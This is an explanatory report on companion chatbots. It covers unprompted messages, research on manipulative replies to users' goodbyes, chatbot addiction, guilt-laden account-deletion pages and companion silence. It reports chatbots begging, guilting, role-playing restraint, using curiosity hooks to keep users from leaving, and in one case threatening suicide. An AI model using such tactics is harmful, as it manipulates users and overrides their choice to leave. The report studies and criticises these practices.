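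Every three minutes, a timer called a heartbeat triggered an attempt to contact each user. The software started from the recent conversation, a stored memory, or a topic of Lita's own. Other companions can write after a set length of silence or follow up on something the user mentioned, such as an exam on Tuesday.

The software then gave the model material from memory, and the model used a selection of it to draft a message. Lita kept the last 20 turns of conversation, up to 100 facts about each user, a small set of observations about the user's habits, and up to 50 notes the model had written about Lita.

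A separate call to a language model decided whether to send the draft, under the instruction "when in doubt, false", meaning don't send. It could approve a draft that raised a clearly new topic, referred to a specific past episode, or made a first approach after at least ten minutes of silence. It was instructed to block the draft if the conversation had just ended, if it was late at night and nothing was urgent, or if three unprompted messages had already gone unanswered. It also had to block drafts that restated Lita's last message or repeated a theme from its last five.

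The system logged unsent drafts as well as the messages that users received. An ignored message counted towards the limit of three, so even a user who didn't reply gave the system information.

The model produced 57,038 drafts over the whole period, and the software sent 441 of them as unprompted messages, fewer than one in a hundred. The rule against repeating a recent theme applied in 62.6% of the checks. The model ran every three minutes and kept returning to the same few subjects, so without the second check Lita would have been unbearably repetitive.

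Even after this filtering, users answered only 22.4% of the unprompted messages within an hour, whereas they answered 72.6% of Lita's replies to their own messages. Some may have enjoyed an unprompted greeting without answering it, but the questionnaire offers little evidence of that. Asked whether they would miss talking to Lita, the nine gave an average answer only a quarter of the way up the scale, and one called Lita a "drifting ghost". Their cool reception isn't surprising, since they were IT consultants trying out their colleagues' software rather than lonely people looking for a friend.

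Messages based on a stored memory, which come closest to a friend asking about last week's interview, were the rarest. Lita sent 123 of the 19,734 drafts of this kind, and users answered 22 of those sent. The check was more likely to reject these drafts than other drafts for restating Lita's previous message.

### What keeps a companion quiet

Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, which shows how other developers handle the same choices. They didn't observe the software running or measure its effects on users, so the descriptions cover only what it is built to do.

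The add-on dylan-heartbeat gives an existing chat setup periodic wake-ups, a timeline, a diary and phone notifications. The pulse project coordinates a companion's persona, memory and journal, and uses heartbeats to create continuity between conversations. Miru and N.E.K.O are complete companion applications, and Miru can also observe the user's screen. The assistants Leon and Sentient do some work without being asked, and Sentient also makes unprompted suggestions. Users can pick a social role for Sentient, which could make it close to a companion.

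Developers of companion chatbots have less evidence than developers of assistants for deciding which unprompted messages to hold back. An assistant's warning about a late train is either useful or not, but a companion's message saying "I was just thinking about you" can't be judged that way.

The projects also differ in what they do by default. The companion in dylan-heartbeat writes unless the model produces its "no action" marker, whereas Lita's second check blocked the message in uncertain cases.

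Suppose Ruth tells her companion at one o'clock that she is going to her sister's, says goodbye, and doesn't look at her phone until six. If dylan-heartbeat is set to wake the model once an hour, the model has to stay silent five times in a row to leave her alone. If it stays silent nine times in ten, the chance of an undisturbed afternoon is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a wake-up every 15 minutes, it has to stay silent 20 times, and the chance falls to 12%. These figures are invented and assume that each decision is independent, but they show why a model that usually stays silent can still be a nuisance if the timer wakes it often.

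N.E.K.O would handle the same afternoon differently, because it pauses unprompted messages after a goodbye. Once Ruth said she was leaving, it would send her none until the pause ended, no matter how often a timer went off or what the model might otherwise have added.

The weakness of this arrangement is that people often leave without saying so. Ruth might have gone to answer the door or be at her sister's, but Miru treats a user's absence as coldness. Miru also stores impressions that the model has formed, so a mistaken impression that Ruth is losing interest could affect later conversations. Absence has many ordinary causes, and a companion chatbot would do better not to infer one without evidence.

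Lita also had a rule to stay silent when a conversation had "just ended", but this was the reason for its silence in only 0.1% of the checks. Either the colleagues seldom closed a conversation formally, or "just ended" covered too short a time for the rule to matter much. Such a rule needs to specify how long the chatbot waits, and a few minutes is too short for someone who has gone out for the afternoon.

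Interruptions can be welcome, as they were to the woman in Feng and colleagues' interviews whose companion looked up a school's website. But she and the other interviewees had made an effort to get a companion that could act on its own, and a person who has set up a timer can usually change it. Someone who downloads a finished app has not made that choice and may be able to change only the settings the company provides.

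The code study may not describe commercial apps, because hobby projects publish their code while Replika, Character.AI and Meta keep theirs private. A company might have stricter limits, because it has lawyers and complaints to worry about, or looser ones, because it earns money when people come back. The open-source projects show which designs are possible and how differently developers can treat the same silence, but not which designs most users encounter.

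### What Meta planned and what apps send

In the summer of 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked training materials showing that Meta was developing chatbots that would write first to people on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The work was part of an internal effort called Project Omni. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the purpose was to bring users back and improve retention, the share of people who keep using a service.

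The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* reports that a chatbot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up, and no more if the user didn't respond. Freelancers working for Alignerr, a company that prepares training data, simulated such messages and checked that they were friendly, relevant and within the rules. They were also told to keep the chatbots off emotional or controversial topics that the user hadn't raised. In one sample message, the chatbot said it hoped the user had had a pleasant day and asked about favourite new soundtracks.

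Reports differ on the 14-day limit. TechCentral.ie describes it as 14 days after the user's first interaction with the chatbot, which would mean that someone who talks to a Meta character every day stops getting follow-ups after two weeks. On The Decoder's reading, that person would keep qualifying for follow-ups as long as they kept talking to the character, and the heaviest users would get the most follow-ups.

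Meta's rule of stopping after one unanswered message is stricter than Lita's limit of three, even though Meta wanted retention and Lita's developers were running a small experiment. A commercial motive evidently doesn't rule out restraint, perhaps because a company with so many users has a lot to lose by pestering them. But the rule applies only when the user doesn't reply. Even a brief answer counts as success by the project's own measure, and the reported conditions don't distinguish users who were glad to hear from the chatbot from those who answered to be polite.

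Meta confirmed that it had tested follow-up messages from characters made in its AI Studio, but wouldn't tell Business Insider which features were already available to the public. It is still unclear how widely its chatbots write first.

Replika has been more open about doing so. Its *How do I set up my app's notifications* tells users that once they switch notifications on, messages will arrive "throughout the day", some to check how they are feeling and others to return to a past conversation. The company's 2026 update made outreach a selling point. Replika's listing in Apple's app store advertises "proactive check-ins" and suggestions, and invites users to connect other apps so that the companion can "show up at the right moments". In *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* (Klochko, 2026), the company's chief executive promises an AI that follows up, prompts users to contact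 people in their lives, and sends a poem "just because".

A notification that tells users to call an old friend is better than one that tells them to open the app, but either one brings them back to Replika, at least while they read it. The company could show that the first kind works by reporting how many users then called the friend.

The evidence on Character.AI is thinner. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in January that some users were getting "away messages" from characters they hadn't used in months. If those reports are accurate, the platform was far more persistent than Meta's rules would have allowed, since a conversation left for months is no longer active. Axios found that companion platforms also often send emails meant to bring users back. These emails serve the same purpose as messages from a character but are less intimate.

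WaifuStack, a blog about building companions for the messaging app Telegram, explains that an unprompted message changes the user's thought from "I'm talking to a bot" to "she was thinking about me". It compares these messages to push notifications and email marketing. This is one hobbyist's view, not evidence of what larger companies intend. The same message makes a companion feel caring and brings a customer back, and a user can't tell from reading it which purpose decided when it was sent.

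### An experiment on peer support

A good reason to let a chatbot write first is that people under strain often don't ask for help. A chatbot that waits for them to start won't reach them on the days when they could use it most. Friends get in touch for this reason, and a message such as "How did it go with the landlord?" can reach somebody who would never have brought the subject up.

*ComPeer* (2024) introduced and tested a chatbot for peer support, the kind of encouragement and advice that people get from others in a similar position. The chatbot used what it learned about the user from their conversations to decide what support to offer unprompted. For one week, 24 participants used either this chatbot or one that spoke only after the user started a conversation. Those with the proactive version managed their stress better over time, felt that they got more good advice, and interacted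 with the chatbot more.

This is the most direct evidence that outreach can help, since the comparison was with a chatbot that never wrote first. But the evidence is limited. Only 24 people were divided between the two versions, so a few unusual participants could sway the result, and after just a week the unexpected messages may still have felt new. People also interacted more with the chatbot that wrote first. If that was why they were calmer, a daily reminder they set themselves might have helped as much.

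ComPeer was built to reduce stress, and its developers measured stress. The proactive version did better, as it would have if they had measured only how much people used it, but usage alone would not have shown whether it helped. The experiment supports unprompted messages from companions designed and tested in the same way, but gives much less support to a simulated girlfriend that messages users because they haven't opened the app recently.

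Users can also welcome unprompted remembering for its own sake. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of how companions should use memory, quotes a participant who felt more immersed when the companion "can remember on his own". Another participant used the role-play app Xingye every day but had turned off its proactive messages.

### Interruption and the duty to reply

Experiments with other kinds of chatbot suggest that people object mainly to the timing of unprompted messages. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes PEARL, an AI helper for a game in which players place pieces on a track. Four of the ten players disliked its interruptions. One found it "jarring" to get advice while still placing a piece, and another complained that it gave the answer before being asked. Several valued the same explanations when they had asked for them.

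In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), people were much happier with an AI that started conversations about their online feed. They rated its initiative 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability and felt no less in control than people who had to start the chat themselves. The AI waited until they had scrolled past about 20 items, then made an observation and offered choices they could dismiss with one tap. PEARL, by contrast, commented after every move. In an earlier test of a more eager version of the feed AI, though, two people said it felt like having someone looking over their shoulder.

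A companion on a phone has a harder task than either of these, because it usually can't tell what the user is doing. One reviewer in Replika's app store listing complained that the companion kept offering breakfast at four in the afternoon. Better timing requires more information, such as when the user is in a meeting, which is presumably why Replika asks for access to other apps and Miru monitors the screen. Users may reasonably prefer a few badly timed messages to a companion that reads their calendar. Letting users choose a fixed hour for messages would avoid both problems.

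An unprompted message from a companion can also make the user feel she owes it an answer, which a game helper's advice is unlikely to do. A human friend spends some time and attention on writing a message, so ignoring it is a little unkind. Lita's software generated 57,038 drafts without anyone giving them any thought, and only the user's attention was at stake. But the habit of answering is strong, and she may still feel obliged to reply even if she knows how little effort the message took.

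In another review in Replika's listing, a user who was sometimes too busy to say hello all day wished the companion could have another AI to talk to in the meantime, because "he has mentioned boredom and loneliness before". The user loved the app and wasn't complaining, but an ordinary busy day had become something to make up for. After a companion has mentioned being bored and lonely, even an unprompted "Hi, how's your day?" may read as a reproach.

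This is one review, and neither ComPeer's main results nor Lita's reply rates measure guilt. A researcher could easily measure it by asking people, after each unprompted message, whether they answered because they wanted to or because they felt they should. A high reply rate would be much less impressive if half the people replied out of obligation. Pressure on people who are trying to leave a conversation is a separate issue, and companies have more direct ways of applying it.

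### What a binding "no" needs

A user can refuse contact by typing "please don't message me at work", by swiping away notifications, or by changing a setting. In the first two cases, the software has to interpret the refusal and determine where to store it. Feng and colleagues found that a companion system can store refusals where the user can't see them. She then can't check whether the system recorded her refusal correctly, or treated "not now" as "never" or as "try again in an hour".

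Storing a refusal as a note in the companion's memory is risky, because the note may not last. Lita was supposed to raise the confidence of a stored observation about a user's habits whenever a new observation matched it. But the software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, and the Japanese entries had no spaces, so it never found a match. Because every observation stayed at its starting confidence, Lita deleted the oldest ones when the store was full, and 73.6% of the observations were gone by the end of the study.

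Nothing suggests that Lita kept refusals in this store. If it had, a user's request to be left alone in the evenings would probably have disappeared within a month, and making the request three times would not have strengthened the note. The people who talked to Lita most would have been the most likely to lose such a note. Lita kept 12 of 61 observations for the most active participant and 10 of 15 for the least active.

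The users couldn't see any of this. They gave Lita's recall of past conversations a fairly good score, and a separate store of facts worked properly. Commands in Slack let them list what Lita currently remembered and inferred about them, but not what had disappeared. Ikeda and Ishikawa themselves found the fault only in an audit months later. Reading the code could also mislead, because Lita's files included a weekly step to consolidate its memories that no other part of the program ever called.

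Some commercial apps have begun to show users what they store. The New Girl's *Your Companions Remember What You Share And Now You Can See It* (2026) announced a panel listing what a companion has stored about the user's personality, relationship and shared history. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* wanted to be able to inspect, change or delete such memories. A panel like this would let a user notice that her companion had recorded her request for quiet as moodiness. It wouldn't by itself stop the next unprompted message, because a model can still send one when the stored note is accurate.

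A user's refusal of unprompted messages is binding only if the model can't override it. The software would store that choice as a separate setting, and ordinary program code would check it immediately before sending an unprompted message. If the setting is off, the code would discard the message, whatever it says. Lita's limit of three unanswered messages was an instruction to a language model, which can misjudge or miscount. Ordinary code can count reliably, so it should enforce rules this simple.

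The setting would have to cover every route to the user. Someone who has told one character to stop shouldn't hear from another the next day, or get an email from the company saying that the first one misses her. Switching off a phone's notifications isn't enough, since it may only hide the alerts. The companion could keep sending messages, which she would find the next time she opened the app. If a fault prevents the software from reading the setting, the safe response is to send nothing.

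A language model is still useful here, because people will keep refusing messages in ordinary words. When Ruth types "stop texting me", the model could recognise a refusal and ask whether she means today or for good. Her answer would update the setting, which she could see and reverse but the model couldn't change. The companion shouldn't write later to ask whether she has changed her mind, because that is the contact she refused. It could ask once, in a conversation she had started.

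When a user asks a companion to stop messaging temporarily, the end date matters. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* asked for something iced on a hot day, and the companion warned against cold drinks because it was relying on an old preference. A request for quiet during exams can also become outdated, and a student who wanted to hear from her companion again in July might wonder why it had lost interest.

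If companies must always honor a user's choice to turn off unprompted messages, some people will miss check-ins that would have helped them. A user who turns off contact in anger may be the one who most needs a kind message the following week. Judging by ComPeer's results, this is a real loss, though present evidence suggests a small one. But if a company overrode a refusal, it would be hard to tell whether it did so for the user's own good or to keep them using the app, and users would soon learn that they couldn't trust the setting.

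Outside researchers could test all this without seeing a company's code. They would open accounts on Replika, Character.AI and Meta's services, chat for two weeks, tell the chatbots in various everyday phrasings not to message them again, and then stay away for two months. A second set of accounts would go silent without making that request. If both sets received the same number of messages, the requests had no effect.

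## What chatbots do when users try to leave

When a user says goodbye, a companion chatbot has one more chance to keep her talking. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, partly because the researchers searched whole conversations to include people who had tried to leave and then stayed, and a longer conversation has more messages in which a goodbye such as "gtg" could appear. Still, the people who talk to an app most probably also say goodbye to it most often.

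### How six apps answer a goodbye

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They used GPT-4o to simulate the user, with instructions to chat naturally and ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, using a new profile or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats couldn't affect the result. Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

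| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
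| Curiosity hook (the paper's "fear of missing out") | Hints at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes the user as unable to go without permission | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | Another question about the user's weekend (invented for illustration) | 3% |

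The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness app, produced none. With 200 replies per app, chance could easily explain the gap between PolyBuzz and Talkie, but not the gap between either of them and Chai.

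Across the five apps that used these tactics, 37.4% of replies were manipulative (374 of 1,000). "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The paper's abstract gives a rate of 43% for all six apps, but this doesn't match the paper's results, because including the sixth app, Flourish, lowers the rate to 31%. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas on an updated version of the work, gives the rate as "over one-third".

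Some of these replies are mild. Few people would call it manipulation if a friend said "You're leaving already?" at the end of an evening. Without all 128 replies that included this tactic, 246 remain. In these, about a quarter of the five apps' replies, the chatbot begged, pressed, teased, held on to the user or ignored the goodbye.

The audit is good evidence that popular apps often answer a near-stranger this way, but weaker evidence of how often real users get such replies. A woman who writes that she has to collect her daughter from school might get a kinder answer than GPT-4o did. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and creators may have made some of them possessive on purpose. The grabbed arm looks like a line from a role-play, where characters narrate their actions.

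Real users have described similar behaviour, though. Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said their companions asked constant follow-up questions and urged them to come back soon when they stepped away.

### Whether manipulative farewells keep people talking

In May 2025, De Freitas and his co-authors tested the tactics on 1,161 adults recruited online and paid $3 each. Everyone chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to choose one of three goodbyes and send it. Jessie answered either with a neutral farewell, which wished the user a calm and peaceful day, or with a line that used one of five tactics. The researchers didn't test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the chat or continue for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't mention this in advance.

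After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages, so at least three-quarters of them sent none. After the curiosity hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60, nearly 16 times as many. The paper's widely repeated figure of "up to 14×" seems to come from dividing the increase, 3.37 messages, by 0.23.

Both multiples are so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral farewell. The multiple for time is smaller. People stayed for 98 seconds after the hook and 16 seconds after the neutral farewell, a difference of about 80 seconds. They typed about 17 words in that time, or fewer than five per message. The other four tactics also kept people significantly longer than the neutral farewell did, with averages of 42 to 63 seconds and about one to one and a half messages.

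Comparing the other lines with the neutral farewell makes them look somewhat more effective, because the neutral farewell closes the conversation and they all invite an answer. Some of their effect may come simply from giving the user something to reply to. A friendly question such as "Have a good evening! Are you doing anything nice?" would do that too, but nobody tested how long it would keep people talking.

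### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative line, 50 for each tactic. In three-quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving. Many were polite. When Jessie asked "Don't I matter to you at all?", one participant answered "You have been more than enough". Even after Jessie grabbed them by the arm, 43.5% of those who wrote back were courteous, and one offered to return "after 8:00 pm EST".

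When the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, about a third of the replies were negative ("weirdo..."). So were a fifth of the replies to Jessie's claim to exist solely for the user. One person answered that claim with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies.

Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when they read Jessie's farewell. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which checks whether a line raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly chatted more. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five lines, but not why they stayed longer. This is what one would expect if angry people sent a quick retort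 and left.

Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people kept chatting. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, because people rarely feel guilty towards someone they met 15 minutes ago. The result is therefore a poor guide to long relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites Replika users who described guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion when they deleted their account or left it idle. A line such as "I need you" may work much better on them than on people who had just met Jessie.

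A second live experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the curiosity hook depends on how long the user has been talking. Participants chatted for either five or 15 minutes, then got the hook or the neutral farewell. The hook worked again, and the length of the chat made no significant difference, so an app doesn't need to build a relationship before this tactic works. But the experiment tested only the hook, and only after short chats, so it can't show whether pleading becomes more effective after six months.

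In the second experiment, the hook kept people in the chat without making it more appealing. Their expected enjoyment of continuing averaged about 57 out of 100 with or without the hook, so they didn't dislike the chat.

Curiosity may explain less of the hook's effect than the paper suggests. The ratings of curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. In the first experiment, the hook added about 80 seconds and more than three messages. If it was roughly as effective this time, most of its effect came from something else, and politeness is a likely candidate. The researchers counted replies such as "Sure what is it?" as curiosity, but that is the polite answer to somebody who says they have one more thing to tell you, whether you are curious or not.

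### Which tactics people hold against the app

A company that keeps users chatting a little longer might lose them as customers. In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. They read a short exchange in which a user said "I'm going to head off now" and the companion replied with one of the same five lines or with "Okay. That's all for now." They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table compares these ratings with the results of the first live experiment.

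| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages in live chats | Seconds in live chats | Intent to quit | Intent to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

People rated coercive and needy lines poorly. These lines also made people more inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued. Restraint scored 37 on that question, compared with 17 for the neutral reply. The curiosity hook didn't differ significantly from the neutral reply on any of these ratings.

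Emotional neglect looks like a poor choice for a company. It drew the fewest extra messages and made people want to quit almost as much as restraint did, yet it made up a fifth of the manipulative replies in the audit. A developer who had tested these lines carefully would probably have dropped it. This is a reason to suspect that much of the begging comes from the models' training text or the characters' instructions, and that nobody chose it for its results. However, the experiment's participants were imagining an app they had never used, so companies may know something about their loyal users that it missed.

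The curiosity hook is more worrying, even though it is the least unpleasant to read. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, De Freitas argued that tactics people don't recognize as manipulative may be particularly pernicious. A company that compared farewells would find that the hook kept users longest without prompting complaints or driving customers away. Software trained to increase time spent in the app could end up using the hook without anyone deciding to manipulate users.

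People do seem to notice the hook. Participants in the last experiment rated it as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to hold that against the app. They may have been right not to mind very much, since 80 seconds is a small loss and "Before you go" is harmless when a friend says it because they have news.

How much time users lose depends on how often this happens. If a user said goodbye once a day and the hook always worked as well as it did on Jessie's users, she would lose about eight hours a year. A company with a million such users would gain almost 23,000 hours of use every day. The effect might well wear off once people noticed that the "one more thing" was never worth hearing. The updated work offers some support for this, as the HBS AI Institute reports that people who thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them were less likely to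 stay out of curiosity.

### How far the results apply

The participants in the live experiments were paid to chat with a stranger, and said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Some may have stayed because they thought Jessie's "one more thing" was part of the task, especially as the instructions had just told them to wait for her response. But they had already chatted for the required time and knew of no reward for staying, so they had good reason to leave. It is hard to say which mattered more.

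The researchers also did not follow anyone over time, so the experiments cannot show whether users who kept chatting after saying goodbye stayed up late, or felt irritated and talked less the next day. The experiments included only adults, but many companion users are teenagers. Leaving a 15-minute chat is also very different from ending a relationship. One companion described in Chen and Hiniker's interviews responded to the end of a relationship with a threat of suicide.

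As of December 2026, the work does not appear to have been published in a journal or replicated by another team. However, the researchers replicated the curiosity result themselves and registered their plans for all the live experiments in advance. The finding that these lines delay people is therefore fairly secure for brief chats, but nobody has shown how much they delay regular users.

The audit is also more than a year old, and newer tests don't repeat it. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions to a simulated user instructed to push them towards a particular harm. Preventing the user from leaving was one of 135 harmful behaviours it covered. Across all 135, companions misbehaved in 9.8% of conversations when they replied once and in 28.1% when they replied seven times. With seven replies, the rate ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for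 Qwen3-32B.

Liao and colleagues don't report a separate overall rate for clinging to the user, and their simulated users were designed to make the companions fail. But their results suggest that the choice of model matters a lot, and that an audit with only four exchanges before the goodbye could miss behaviour that appears later.

General assistants have improved in some respects. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 26 models for nine unwanted social behaviours, including "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. xAI's Grok-3 failed 67.3% of all the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. The main test scores only the reply to a user's opening message, so it provides little evidence of how models respond when users try to leave. It also tests the models in their default character rather than in a persona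 such as Ani's.

### People who want to stop altogether

Some users want to give up a chatbot and find they can't. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. In 125 of these, the writer was absorbed in role-play and invented worlds. In another 86, the writer was attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 the writer compulsively asked it questions. The rest didn't give enough detail to classify.

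Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation with the chatbot and 32% described it interfering with other parts of life. In 23%, the user had been unable to cut down, and in 19% they felt bad when they couldn't chat. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said their chest hurt when they tried to do anything else.

UBC's announcement of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), acknowledges that AI addiction isn't a clinical diagnosis. Some psychologists doubt that the label fits. Shen and colleagues didn't see tolerance in its usual form, where a person needs more and more time to get the same effect. They also searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the entries come from people who already saw themselves as addicted, and the study can't show how common the problem is. But even if "addiction" is the wrong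 word, the accounts of lost schoolwork and repeated failures to quit describe real trouble.

The study's main explanation for why such people stay is that they can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. It gives little support to the idea that pleading is the main reason. Only 11 entries in the companion group pointed to emotional manipulation through human-like design, slightly fewer than the 13 that pointed to the chatbot's agreeableness. Many users would still find it hard to give up an app that politely let them leave every time.

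Simply trying to stop helped 13 people and didn't help 15. Replacing the chatbot seemed to work better. Role-players described hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories, as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. Making real connections helped all four people in the companion group who rated it, but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are small, and people may be more likely to post about a remedy that worked.

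### The account-deletion page

Deleting the app or the account is one of the most common ways these users try to quit. In 2025, people who began to delete a Character.AI account saw a pop-up asking whether they were sure. It warned that they would lose their characters, chats and posts, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". One Reddit user found the "we" manipulative and thought children who read it would be upset and change their minds.

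Some of this warning was useful, because deletion was permanent and a person who had written a hundred stories with a character needed to know that the stories would disappear. The mention of shared love contained no information about what the company would erase. It resembles what designers call "confirm-shaming", such as when a shop labels the button for refusing an offer "No, I like paying full price".

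The pop-up, like Replika's blurred photographs, is better evidence of a company's choices than a chatbot's replies are, because it was a fixed message that Character.AI showed people when they tried to delete their accounts. In UBC's announcement, Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, refers to "deliberate design decisions by some of the corporations involved", which seems a fair description here. It is not known whether the message stopped anyone from leaving. Character.AI could find out by showing a plain warning instead to half of the people who start to delete their accounts, then comparing how many in each group go through with it.

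A curiosity hook during an ordinary goodbye keeps a user for another minute or two, but someone who has decided to quit and then gives in on the deletion page may keep using the chatbot for months. The research covered by 404 Media recommends making deletion straightforward. Namvarpour and colleagues, writing about teenagers, advise that users should be able to leave without guilt or emotional pressure, and that the chatbot should show no jealousy, neediness or distress when they do.

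A good deletion page might also help people feel that the relationship is over. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people were better able to reach closure when they had chosen the ending themselves and it was clearly final. This is a reason to tell users bluntly, as the pop-up did, that deletion cannot be undone. It also complicates the case for a grace period in which users can restore a deleted account. A month-long grace period would protect someone who deletes a companion in anger and later regrets it, but it would also give someone trying to quit a month in which to go back. The page could let users choose between a grace period and immediate, permanent deletion.

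## Silence, coldness, blocking and disappearance

A companion chatbot sometimes turns curt, blocks a user or stops answering, even after a year of conversation. The user may feel rejected whether the cause is an instruction in the persona, a safety rule, a technical fault or a decision by the company. An apology might help if the character was instructed to sulk, but it won't fix a failed server.

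### Four causes of withdrawal

| Cause | Documented case | What the user might think | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persona | Characters on Friend.com could block users | "I've made her angry" | A designer decided that characters could block people |
| A safety rule | Claude can end a chat with a persistently abusive user | "It never wants to talk to me again" | The model closed one chat, and the user can start another |
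| A fault or delay | Users of companion apps complained of delayed reactions | "He's ignoring me" | The software or the connection was slow |
| A change or closure by the company | A "grandfather" on the Chinese app Doubao stopped accepting messages in July 2026 | "He has blocked me" | The company withdrew the feature |

There is little evidence that companies use silence deliberately. Blocking (as on Friend.com) and coldness (as in Ani's instructions) are better documented. As of December 2026, there appears to be no reliable account of a major companion app that withholds replies for hours as punishment or delays them to keep users waiting.

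A company could program a chatbot to delay its replies after an insult without anyone noticing, because the pause would look like a slow server. Researchers could check by opening many accounts with the same character, then sending insults from half of them and friendly messages from the other half at the same times of day. If replies to the insults consistently took longer, a slow server would be an unlikely explanation.

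A delay can also be part of a story the user has chosen. In July 2026 the games studio miHoYo released Olivia Lin, a companion who reads letters and writes back, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*. Because people expect letters to take time, few would feel snubbed if a character like her took a day to answer.

Silence that ends when the user pays is better documented. *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (刘, 任 and 陈, 2026), an article for the Chinese business newspaper *Economic Observer*, describes a user who tried Maoxiang, a companion app from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. After 15 to 20 minutes of chat, the app announced that her "energy" had run out. She could wait (from about ten minutes to much longer), watch an advertisement, or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. The app did tell her how to continue, but "energy" makes a usage limit sound like tiredness. A user may feel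 differently about paying if she thinks her companion is worn out than if she knows she has reached a quota.

An employee of ByteDance's cloud business, which supplies companion companies, told the same reporters that a breakdown can set off serious complaints and drive users away. Companies therefore have a good commercial reason to tell users when something is broken, instead of leaving them to wonder what they did wrong.

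### Why being ignored hurts

Psychologists often study exclusion with Cyberball, a computer game in which the participant plays catch with two or more other players who are really part of the program. As *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* explains, included participants get their fair share of throws, while excluded ones get the ball at the start and then never again. More than 19,500 people had played it for research by the time of that review.

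In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) tried to make the exclusion so trivial that nobody would mind it. In their first study, some participants believed the other players were people, while others believed they were playing against a computer. Exclusion lowered ratings of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence by comparable amounts in both groups.

In the second study, the researchers also told some participants that the other players were following a script, which meant those players couldn't be excluding anyone out of dislike. Participants who were told this found exclusion about as unpleasant as those who weren't. *Mobile Health Interventions* notes that excluded players also felt angry.

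According to *Facing ostracism*, later experiments found that people still feel excluded even when catching the ball costs them money, or when they think the players leaving them out belong to the Ku Klux Klan. Zadro and her colleagues took their own results as strong evidence of a primitive, automatic sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion.

If that is right, a user who knows her companion is software can still be hurt when it ignores her. Telling her that a rule caused the silence may not prevent the initial hurt, since knowing about a script didn't prevent it in the second study. But an explanation could still affect what she does next, such as whether she spends the evening apologising.

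The experiments don't show how much a companion's silence hurts. In Cyberball, the excluded person watches the others keep playing, whereas a silent companion usually isn't talking to somebody else in front of the user. The game is also short, and its players are strangers. Silence from a companion that has said good night to a user for two years might hurt far more. On the other hand, a user who has seen apps crash before may just assume that this one has.

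Failing to find a difference between exclusion by people and exclusion by computers doesn't prove that the effects are equal, because a modest difference could have been missed. The evidence is stronger that exclusion hurts even when people know a computer is doing it. *Excluded by Robots* (2021) cites similar results from studies in which participants knew that the other players were computer-generated humanoid characters, which are closer to a companion with a face and a name.

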